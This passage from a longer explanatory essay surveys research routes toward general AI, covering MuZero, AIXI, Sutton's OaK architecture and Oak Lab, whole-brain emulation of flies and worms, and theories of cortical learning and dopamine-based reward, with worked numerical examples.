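MuZero trains three networks together. The first turns the recent screens, or the position on the board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, the world model, takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward for the move. The third takes a hidden state, estimates its value, and gives each possible move a probability. By applying the world model repeatedly, the program can follow a sequence of moves without playing them.

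Before each real move, MuZero runs many such imagined lines, 50 of them in Atari games and 800 in board games. At every point along a line it picks the move with the highest score. Slightly simplified, the score is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines that have tried this move, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of lines that have passed through this point, n is the number of those that chose this move, and c is a constant of about 1.25. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

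Suppose the search has tried 20 lines from a junction in Pac-Man. Fifteen went left, with an average result of 0.5, and five went right, with an average of 0.6. The network's initial probabilities were 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Left scores 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74 and right scores 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88, so the next line goes right. If 20 of the first 50 lines go left and 30 go right, the search has changed a 70 to 30 preference for left into a 60 to 40 preference for right.

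MuZero then makes a move and stores what happened. It is more likely to choose moves that the search tried more often. Training uses the stored games to adjust the three networks so that their predicted rewards come closer to the rewards received, their predicted values to the returns that followed, and their move probabilities to how often the search tried each move. At the junction, the probabilities shift from 70 to 30 towards 40 to 60. The next search therefore starts from a better guess, which it can improve further.

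MuZero used this loop to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi, do slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. It is a good example of direct design on a small scale because people wrote the loop and can explain every step, the reward is the game's score or result, and nobody supplied any tactics.

It also shows how much work remains. Each game needed its own training run and its own set of weights. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version that made more use of its stored games used 200 million, or about 39 days. The world model also advances only one action at a time. Each action in an Atari game lasts about a fifteenth of a second, so a plan for a ten-hour journey would need 540,000 steps at that pace.

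### An ideal agent that no computer can run

One can also ask what the best possible learner of this type would be if computing power were unlimited. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave an exact answer in 2000 with AIXI, an agent that exists only as mathematics. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. It throws out the programs that conflict with anything it has observed, and then picks the way of behaving, π, that maximises

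Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × G(π, q)

The sum runs over every remaining program q, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits and G(π, q) is the total reward π would earn if q correctly described the world. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more, much as in Occam's razor.

If two programs, 100 and 110 bits long, both fit everything seen so far in a game of Pac-Man, AIXI gives the shorter one 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. If the shorter program predicts 50 points for turning left and the longer one predicts none, the weighted average for turning left is about 49.95. If both predict 20 points for turning right, AIXI turns left.

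No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will run for ever without producing an answer. Hutter also defined a version limited to programs of length l and running time t, which needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every decision. At a length of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to try.

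AIXI shows that one can specify a general reward-seeking learner exactly and briefly, without building in knowledge of a particular world. The claim that it is the best possible learner is weaker than it first looked. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a perverse choice of programming language for describing possible worlds can make AIXI stick to one way of behaving, because it then gives overwhelming weight to worlds where any departure brings low reward. They also showed that every possible agent is optimal in one of the main senses in which AIXI was supposed to be.

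Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of predictors, and the full calculation with a search through sampled futures. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Its structure is close to MuZero's, with a learned model, a search and a reward.

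AIXI proves that a short specification of a general learner exists, but the learner it specifies is inefficient. The human genome, at less than a gigabyte, is evidence that a fairly short specification of an efficient learner exists too, but evolution needed an enormous search to find it. Neither shows that engineers can find an efficient learner within a few decades. AIXI also takes its reward as given, so it doesn't help designers choose one.

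### The five steps of OaK

The most detailed plan for getting from MuZero to something more general is *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. It divides the work into twelve steps. The agent learns only from ordinary experience, meaning its observations, actions and rewards, without a special training set or access to the inner workings of its world. In line with *The Bitter Lesson*, the plan gives human help a low priority.

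Step eleven is an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". It is meant to let an agent plan in large steps that it has worked out for itself. A person planning a trip, for example, thinks about flying to another city, not about the muscle movements involved in walking to the gate. The abstract of Sutton's 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes a five-step progression, which the Pac-Man maze can illustrate.

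The agent first constructs a feature, a property of its situation that may be worth noticing, such as being at a junction with no ghost nearby. It then sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation with that feature. Next it learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here, the option takes it to a safe junction. It then learns a model that predicts the option's outcome and plans with that model, treating the whole manoeuvre as one step.

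Planning with options can take far less computation than searching through individual moves. Suppose the model predicts that one option will take 12 moves, collect rewards with a discounted total of 40, and end in a situation worth 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, that option is worth 40 + 0.9¹² × 100, or about 68. Another option takes 3 moves, collects 20, and ends in a situation worth 60, so it is worth 20 + 0.9³ × 60, or about 64. The agent can choose between them by comparing these two values, whereas a search through every sequence of 12 moves, with four possible moves at each point, would have to cover nearly 17 million sequences.

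The learner then builds more abstract features from those that prove useful for planning, and the cycle repeats. The only limit Sutton gives is computing power.

Parts of the cycle already work on a small scale. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sutton and colleagues studied how an agent should define its subtasks. An agent told only to reach a junction might run past a ghost on the way. A reward-respecting subtask keeps the ordinary rewards and adds a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature, such as a junction, is present, so a dangerous short cut isn't worth taking. In a simple grid of four rooms, these subtasks appeared to suit the cycle better than the alternatives. Sutton and colleagues left open how an agent should decide which situations to plan about, and described the necessary methods as "yet to be invented".

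*Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) describes two larger gaps. Deep networks can't reliably keep learning without forgetting what they learned before, and nobody has an efficient way to create useful features from scratch. Current methods use rules of thumb to propose candidate features, then test them.

| Step | State of the art |
|---|---|
| Construct a feature | Unsolved beyond proposing candidates and testing them |
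| Set a subtask | Works in small grid worlds, for features that people supply |
| Learn an option | Ordinary RL can do it; unreliable in deep networks that must keep learning |
| Learn a model of the option | The same |
| Plan with the model | Works in small worlds; how to choose what to plan about is open |

The gap in continual learning affects nearly every row, because every part of an OaK agent is supposed to learn all the time. The Decoder reported that Sutton told an audience OaK will remain out of reach until deep networks can learn continually and reliably.

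In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that his field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it. He allowed that there might be a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed, his former student, offered a narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself. That is a fairer description of what OaK would add, but it also means that the most original part of the design has the least evidence behind it.

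### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, argue that future agents should get most of their data by acting and observing the results. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when RL systems mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from what people had written. They say that good human data is running out in many fields, and that it cannot contain what people have yet to discover.

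Such an agent would live in one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. It might follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on the results. Its rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a resting heart rate or an exam mark, rather than a rater's opinion of an untested answer. It could also develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues had already argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward could be sufficient to produce intelligence in general.

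Their main example from current practice is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to identify which ones worked. The example fits the scaling view equally well, because AlphaProof is a pretrained network that improved through RL on problems with checkable answers. It did not learn from a long stream of experience in a world with no checker.

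The disagreement with the builders of language models is narrower than the slogans suggest. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. Javed said he has no objection to pretraining as long as the model can keep learning afterwards, but he doesn't think anyone can simply add this ability to an existing model. The algorithms he wants to use learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so a developer would have to train a new model with them from scratch.

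### Two new companies

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote in a post, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, that current deep learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". His point usefully corrects the idea that direct design needs only a bigger budget.

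The lab's first research post addresses a basic part of the problem, how much each weight should change after an error. Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size for all the weights. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton and Javed argue that this spreads the blame for every error across the network, which then learns noise along with real patterns. Their method, NetworkIDBD, extends one of Sutton's algorithms, published in 1992, to neural networks.

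The original version, IDBD, is easy to follow. It predicts a number by adding up inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each multiplied by its weight. When the prediction is off by an error δ, each weight changes by

αᵢ × δ × xᵢ

where αᵢ is that weight's own step size. The algorithm also keeps hᵢ, a fading record of the recent changes to the weight, and after each error it adds θ × δ × xᵢ × hᵢ to the logarithm of αᵢ, where θ is a small constant. If the new correction points the same way as the recent ones, the product is positive and the step size grows. If it points the opposite way, the step size shrinks. With θ = 0.1, δ = 1, xᵢ = 1 and hᵢ = 0.5, the step size rises by about 5 per cent, and with hᵢ = −0.5 it falls by about 5 per cent.

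Corrections from a useful input tend to agree until its weight is right, whereas corrections from a flickering, meaningless input tend to cancel out, so that input's step size shrinks and its noise has little effect. The same mechanism might help with forgetting, since weights with tiny step sizes barely change when the learner encounters something new. The Next Web reports that NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the lab's tests where ordinary gradient descent failed. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024) had earlier reported more accurate predictions from SwiftTD, a temporal-difference algorithm with a separate, adjustable step size for each feature. These results concern learning to predict and do not yet amount to an agent that forms its own abstractions and plans with them.

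Sutton proposes to cure forgetting by combining individual step sizes with a second method, which is to keep adding units with random weights to a network while it learns. He and colleagues do this in an algorithm called continual backprop, because gradient descent gradually uses up the random variety present at the start of training. He told Sequoia Capital that combining the two methods well should produce a much better form of continual deep learning, and that the lab hopes to achieve this within a couple of years.

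Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replies that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that runs on 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run such an agent on less than 2,000 watts, but nobody has demonstrated this.

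Javed says the large companies are not trying because a new kind of algorithm will do worse than language models at first, and a company with a successful product cannot switch to something worse. This may well be true. If so, outsiders could learn very little from poor early results about whether the approach is going to work.

According to company records cited by Fortune (2026), the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. The company has since hired one of the researchers behind DiscoRL, a learning rule that DeepMind researchers including Silver published in October 2025. DiscoRL beat every existing rule on a benchmark of Atari games, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports*.

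DiscoRL doesn't fit Byrnes's version of direct design well, because people chose the overall framework but an automated process found the rule for updating the agent's predictions and behaviour. Silver shares the belief in reward and experience, but he seems less committed to the idea that people must write the learner.

### Outside games and simulators

Critics of this approach can point out that its successes come mostly from games and simulators. A game has an exact score and fixed rules, can restart after every failure, and can run faster than real time. Byrnes's own example of what AGI should be able to do is found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A single attempt at that takes years, and a failed company cannot be restarted the way a game can.

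RL has also succeeded outside games. Google used MuZero to improve the compression of YouTube videos, reducing the amount of data by about 4 per cent on average. Jonas Degrave and colleagues (2022) used RL to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. But the reactor's controller learned in a simulator that physicists had built, and video compression also allows endless repetition and has a clear measure of success.

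Philipp Wu and colleagues came closer to answering the critics in *DayDreamer* (2022). They put a four-legged robot on its back, and it learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour. It learned without a simulator, by planning with a world model that it built as it moved. This is good evidence that model-based RL doesn't depend on a simulator. But the task was narrow, and people had carefully written the reward for standing upright and moving forward.

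Sutton and Javed agree with much of the criticism. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, if only because it contains many other agents. Every model of the world will be a rough approximation, and an agent has to keep correcting its model for the part of the world it is in. When Sequoia Capital asked about driverless cars that companies train largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to build the simulator, notice where it differed from real roads, and fix it. He wants the agent to do all of this itself, with a simulator it learns from its own experience.

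His example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. He argues that before a company can generate useful artificial data, experts must work out what that data should look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. His argument seems right for a task nobody understands yet, but it is less persuasive for driving. The engineers' driving simulators evidently work well enough to be useful, and an agent that learned only from its own mistakes would have to make those mistakes on public roads.

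The objection is therefore stronger against existing RL than against direct design as Byrnes, Sutton and Javed describe it, since all of them say that the algorithm they need doesn't exist. But it does show what that algorithm would have to do. An agent that gets one attempt at something lasting years cannot learn it by repetition, the way MuZero learned Pac-Man. It has to do most of its practising inside its own world model, and that model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never been in, at a level of abstraction that nobody chose for it. In OaK this depends above all on the first step, constructing new features, for which Sutton has only a partial method.

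## The view that the brain must be reverse-engineered

Human brains already form new concepts and keep learning for decades. Some researchers conclude that the surest way to AGI is to find out how brains do this, and a few doubt that any other way will work.

Reverse-engineering the brain can mean copying a whole brain, recovering the learning algorithm of the cortex (the folded outer layer that does much of our perceiving and reasoning), or recovering the signals that train the cortex. People often conflate these projects, but they differ in what researchers would not need to understand.

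| Project | What researchers must find out | What they can leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a whole brain | How one particular brain is wired and how its parts respond | Why that wiring produces intelligence |
| Recover the cortex's learning algorithm | How experience changes the connections in the cortex | What any particular brain has learned |
| Recover the training signals | What a brain rewards and attends to from birth, and how this guides learning | Much of the detail of the learner |

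### Copying a brain without understanding it

A successful copy of a human brain would count as AGI under almost any definition, and making it would not require inventing a learning algorithm. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for making one. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would trace every neuron and its connections through the images, and a computer would run a model of the traced brain with a simulated body. The plan requires a list of the brain's parts and rules for how each part responds to the others, but little understanding of how the brain works as a whole.

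Brain emulation also requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which one can summarise what happens instead of copying it. An emulator of an old computer, for example, reproduces what the processor does to the bits and ignores the electric currents. In a brain, that level might be the spikes, or brief electrical pulses, that neurons send each other, or it might be the chemistry of the synapses where neurons connect. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, emulation will fail. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that a model would need at least spiking neurons and at most the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell.

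They thought this would take a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At that resolution, scanning a cubic millimetre takes 8 × 10¹⁴ measurements. A human brain is more than a million times larger, so it would take about 10²¹ measurements, or a zettabyte of data at one byte each. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a similar resolution, and at about a thousandth of a zettabyte for a mouse brain.

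Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first map of a worm's nervous system cost 16,500 dollars per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about 100, largely because software now does most of the tracing. Researchers call a complete wiring diagram a connectome. They have connectomes for small animals and fragments for large ones:

| Animal | Largest map that shows individual synapses | Share of the brain |
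|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems, of some 300 neurons each | All |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain, about 140,000 neurons | All |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 0.2 per cent |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 | 0.00007 per cent |

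A map comes from a dead brain, and it doesn't show exactly how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers need recordings from living animals to measure that. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain, usually at a rate too slow to catch single spikes, and about 1 per cent of a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps to stay far ahead of recordings in mammals, so researchers will have to learn to infer what a neuron does from its structure.

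The mouse map comes from MICrONS, a project that the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded in the hope of improving machine learning. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, and then mapped the same piece of cortex. Ding and colleagues (2025) used both datasets to show that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Another MICrONS team trained a neural network on recordings from several mice until it could predict how the cortex would respond to new videos. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the cortex's outputs without reproducing the process that causes them.

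### What the simulated flies can do

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a working model with very few assumptions. All the neurons in it have the same properties and follow a rule called leaky integrate-and-fire:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how fast the voltage returns to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the strength of a connection is just its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the entire brain, with a plus sign if the connection excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. The researchers set that constant by trial and error.

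Suppose a neuron fires once its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts, and each synapse adds 0.25 millivolts per spike. A spike through a connection with ten synapses then raises the voltage by 2.5 millivolts. Three such spikes make the neuron fire, but only if they arrive close together, because the voltage decays between spikes.

When Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that real flies need to start feeding. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming the antennae. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of a fly's behaviour.

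The company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, attached this model to a simulated body in March 2026. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Taste and touch in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model updates. A few of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body then control the fly's speed, turning, grooming and feeding. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", in a post quoted by Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

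The company claims less in its technical account. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body, and the leg movements come from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour, and hunger, hormones and learning are mostly missing.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a simulated fly walk by connecting its body to a model of a worm's nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they used reinforcement learning to train a network that turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. If a worm's wiring or a random network can produce the same behaviour, the fly's wiring doesn't explain it. Shiu accepted that Eon's fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied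 model. Brunton's result doesn't undermine Shiu's 2024 findings on feeding and grooming, because those did not depend on training a network to produce the behaviour.

The same confusion returned in September 2026, after the release of a connectome covering a male fly's entire central nervous system. The connectome has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and people on social media soon used it to play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had overtrained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw. But Mineault thinks the new map could help a great deal, since it includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. Researchers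 could use real wiring where Eon had to set the connections by hand.

The lack of learning is the most serious gap for AGI. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour, whereas a mammal's cortex depends much more on learning. A copied human brain with fixed synapses would be roughly as unable to form lasting memories as a language model with frozen weights. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require full learning ability even in an emulation that reproduces only the typical behaviour of a species.

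The worm C. elegans is another reason for caution, because researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986 and simulations still reproduce only a few of its behaviours. One of the most detailed, BAAIWorm, models 136 neurons and crawls in zigzags towards a chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals. They also report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much this matters.

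Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. At $100 per neuron, mapping the brain alone would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that mice and humans will take enormous investment. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had a clearer path than AI, whose distance from success no one could measure. They also mentioned the risk that AI would overtake emulation, which present evidence suggests has happened.

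### The search for the cortex's learning algorithm

People who want to recover the cortex's learning algorithm hope to avoid most of this work by finding a single procedure that the whole cortex uses. The cortex looks much the same all over, and in 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region runs the same basic procedure on different inputs. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that when they rerouted ferrets' visual signals at birth to the region that normally handles sound, that region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does.

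To reverse-engineer how the brain learns, researchers would have to find out how synapses change and what information is available to each one as it changes. In an artificial network, gradient descent relies on backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by passing the error back through the later weights. A real synapse seems to have access only to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to the chemicals around it. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks can learn even if the errors travel back through fixed random weights, so brains may not need the exact calculation. But when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and other biologically plausible methods on a large image-recognition task in 2018, the methods did far worse than backpropagation. Nobody knows whether the cortex approximates gradient descent or does something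 else.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta, has the best-known theory of what the cortex computes. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he describes it as some 150,000 columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. A column receives information about what a patch of skin or retina is sensing and where that patch is in relation to the object. As a fingertip moves over a cup, its column stores each feature with its location, such as a smooth curve at one place and a handle at another. Later it recognises the cup by finding the stored object that fits the new features and locations.

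The columns then vote on what the object is. Suppose one fingertip feels a rim that could belong to a cup, a bowl or a jar, and another feels a handle that could belong to a cup, a jug or a saucepan. Only the cup fits both, so the hand can recognise it without moving, whereas a single finger would have to move over the object.

Hawkins modeled the location signals on grid cells, which track an animal's position and are found in an older part of the brain. There is little evidence that every column contains something similar. The theory does work as engineering on a small scale. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty, a program built on the theory, with simulated household objects. It identified objects and their orientation after little training and learned new ones without losing the old. Hawkins believes that abstract thought uses the same machinery, with ideas in place of positions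 on a cup, but the Monty experiments didn't test this.

More recently, *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) argues that the cortex and the cerebellum (a separate structure that helps control movement) run variants of a single memory algorithm. The algorithm stores each piece of information as a small set of active neurons. Given part of a set, it retrieves the stored set that matches best. It learns by switching connections on rather than by adjusting weights. Overmann takes the algorithm's length, about 50 lines of code, as a strong sign of biological plausibility, but this is weak evidence because many short programs have nothing to do with brains. He argues more persuasively that such theories are needed because neuroscientists can describe a neurotransmitter in great detail but know very little about the algorithms that brains run.

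Anthony Zador and colleagues, including Hawkins and LeCun, proposed a wider research programme in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They want neuroscientists and AI researchers to work together on abilities that people share with other animals, such as moving around and coping with surprises, partly because Zador thinks these abilities are largely innate. Their benchmark is an embodied Turing test, which compares an artificial animal's behaviour with that of the living animal. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. This is a sensible way to look for what language models lack, but a system could meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without being able to move physical objects.

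### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The closest known match between the brain and an algorithm is between the activity of dopamine neurons and the temporal-difference error from the Pac-Man example, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The evidence comes from experiments in which Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that received a drop of juice shortly after a signal such as a light.

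In a simple example, the juice has a reward of 1 and γ is 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, every value is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The light's arrival is a surprise, so the error when it comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the expected juice follows, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

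At first the neurons fired in response to the juice. After training they fired in response to the light instead. If no juice came, their activity dropped below normal at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these results with temporal-difference learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

Sutton had published the mathematics in 1988, drawing on psychologists' studies of how animals learn but not on recordings of dopamine. Later, another algorithm came before the matching discovery in the brain. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved their game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible returns instead of the average, and in 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of a similar scheme in the dopamine neurons of mice.

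The best case of agreement between neuroscience and reinforcement learning is the match between dopamine activity and temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that engineers reached first. This shows that people can find part of the brain's method without reverse-engineering the brain, which supports the argument for direct design. Neuroscience still contributed, because the match is a reason to think that temporal-difference learning is worth building on. But the match is incomplete. Some dopamine neurons respond to movement or novelty, and Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that a different learning rule fits dopamine release in mice better.

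### The training signals that evolution built

The equation for δ takes the reward r as given. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, thinks researchers still have the most to learn from the brain about where rewards and other training signals come from. In an essay for Asterisk, he divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that AI researchers have substantially mastered the first two but barely explored the third. A language model is trained mainly on one or two objectives, whereas animals evolved many specific ones, each of which helps them learn what they need for their way of life.

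The essay relies on Byrnes's theory of the brain, which distinguishes a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, in the brainstem and hypothalamus, was mostly hardwired by evolution and supplies rewards and innate reactions. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so the steering subsystem rewards intermediate things such as warmth, play and exploration.

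A baby's steering subsystem cannot contain the concept of a respected colleague, yet an adult feels shame after making a mistake in front of one. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughter. At first, many neurons from the learning subsystem feed into each assessor. Connections that help the prediction survive, and the others fade. In babies, tickling and other mild, harmless threats set off laughter directly. As the child grows, the assessor links laughter to more abstract situations that share this pattern, until a joke can trigger it without any gene for jokes.

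Working out the real signals would mean identifying the steering circuits, what activates each one, and which parts of the learning subsystem each one trains. Biologists have worked out parts of this. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memory or further from it. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social setting, which makes it considerably more complicated than a juice reward. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving a different compartment of a learning centre. In mice, a surprisingly large share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This could be because evolution put detailed instructions there, or because those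 regions run many separate bodily functions.

None of this confirms the theory of Thought Assessors, and Marblestone says testing it would take brain-mapping megaprojects and probably more than a few years. His claim about the other two ingredients is also too strong. He accepts in the same essay that no current AI can learn fully continuously, which looks like an unsolved problem with architectures and learning rules. Byrnes, whose theory he uses, thinks the main learning algorithm is still missing. Marblestone does establish, however, that someone could recover the cortex's algorithm perfectly and still not know what to train it on.

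### Birds, horses and knowing what to copy

Byrnes takes ideas from neuroscience but does not think AGI has to wait for it. He argues that understanding the brain well enough to build a similar learner is far easier than understanding it fully. Many students can train a network to recognise images, but hardly any could explain what each trained neuron does or the physics of the chip the network runs on. On this view, most neuroscience research is about the equivalents of the trained neurons and the chip, while engineers need only the equivalent of the training code.

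Aviation is the usual precedent, and it supports him up to a point. Its pioneers learned from birds without needing to know details such as how feathers grow. Around 1800 George Cayley realised that lift and propulsion were separate problems, although a bird's wing solves both. That allowed designers to keep the wing and drop the flapping. Otto Lilienthal, who studied storks, showed the value of a curved wing. The Wright brothers saw how soaring birds adjust their wing tips to keep their balance, and built a glider whose wings twisted.

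But the Wrights did not know in advance which facts about wings mattered. When their gliders produced less lift than the published figures implied, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested some 200 small wing shapes. Measurements of a wing on its own are still useful once the wing is part of an aircraft. It is less clear that parts of a brain can be tested one at a time. A learning rule might look useless until it is combined with the right rewards, a body and years of experience.

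Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, are based on one idea about the brain's wiring and leave out spikes, brain chemistry and nearly everything else. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular places, and others that respond to an edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980. LeCun and colleagues later trained networks of this type with backpropagation, which did not come from biology. Marblestone acknowledges that the transformer is based even less on the brain.

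A blog post from the software company Galois questions how much of the brain's workings engineers can ignore. It acknowledges that the first car makers probably didn't study horse physiology, but suggests that treating the neuron as the brain's basic unit may be like treating the molecule as the basic unit of a car. It also suggests that the lack of circuit-level theories may be what ultimately limits human-like AGI.

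One example is a calculation that a single standard artificial neuron cannot do. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The calculation, called exclusive or (XOR), requires it to fire when either of two inputs is active alone, but stay silent when both or neither are active. To fire for each input alone, the neuron needs both weights to exceed the threshold. To stay silent without input, it needs a threshold of at least zero. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the neuron fires when both inputs are active. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found that branches of single human neurons respond in a way that can do this calculation.

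This discovery poses little problem for engineers, because three artificial neurons can do the same job with some extra computing power. Leaving out part of the brain's learning rule could be much more serious. If chemical signals in the cortex control which synapses may change and how quickly, as individual step sizes do in Sutton's algorithms, a learner without them might keep forgetting however large it became.

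Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details a faithful emulation needs. To find out, they propose measuring everything possible in worms, fish larvae and flies. This should identify the features needed to reproduce those animals' behaviour, but it may miss whatever matters most for AGI, because none of them has a cortex. Engineers can also start with an artificial learner, add one feature of the brain at a time and keep those that help, as the Wright brothers did with wing shapes.

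The uncertainty about details is therefore a better argument against Byrnes's timing than against his comparison. In the early 2020s he thought researchers might well finish building a brain-like learner within a decade or two. Building one surely requires less knowledge than a full account of the brain, but nobody can say how much less until somebody succeeds. The uncertainty also doesn't show that engineers must study the brain at all. They would have to only if the approaches that ignore it failed, and the most successful AI systems so far have borrowed very little from it.

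## The view that a different kind of model is needed

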